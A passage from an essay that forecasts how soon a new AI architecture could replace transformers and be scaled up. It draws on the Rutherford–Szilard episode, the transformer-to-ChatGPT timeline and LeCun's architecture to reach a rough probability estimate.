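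However, nobody can rule out a breakthrough coming soon. Russell's *Human Compatible* describes how the physicist Ernest Rutherford, in a speech in September 1933, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and thought of the nuclear chain reaction within about a day.

A new method also has to be scaled up. The transformer appeared in 2017 and ChatGPT in 2022, but Alexander attributes most of those five years to building larger models. Labs now own the chips, so a lab that believed in a new method could quickly train a very large model with it. The spread of long reasoning from one public model to every leading lab in about a year supports his view. But it is weaker evidence about an entirely new method, because long reasoning extended existing methods and labs could add it to models they had already trained.

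A replacement for the core would start with fewer advantages. Engineers would have to adapt software and perhaps chips that are tuned for transformers, and a method that learns from physical experience would need data that labs have not collected. LeCun's architecture is four years old, and its published versions have used only a tiny fraction of a frontier model's compute. The chips to scale it up existed throughout that time, but nobody who had enough of them was convinced it was worth doing. If scaling up took two years, a 25% chance of finding an idea as important as the transformer within three years would mean at most a 25% chance of using it at full scale within five years.
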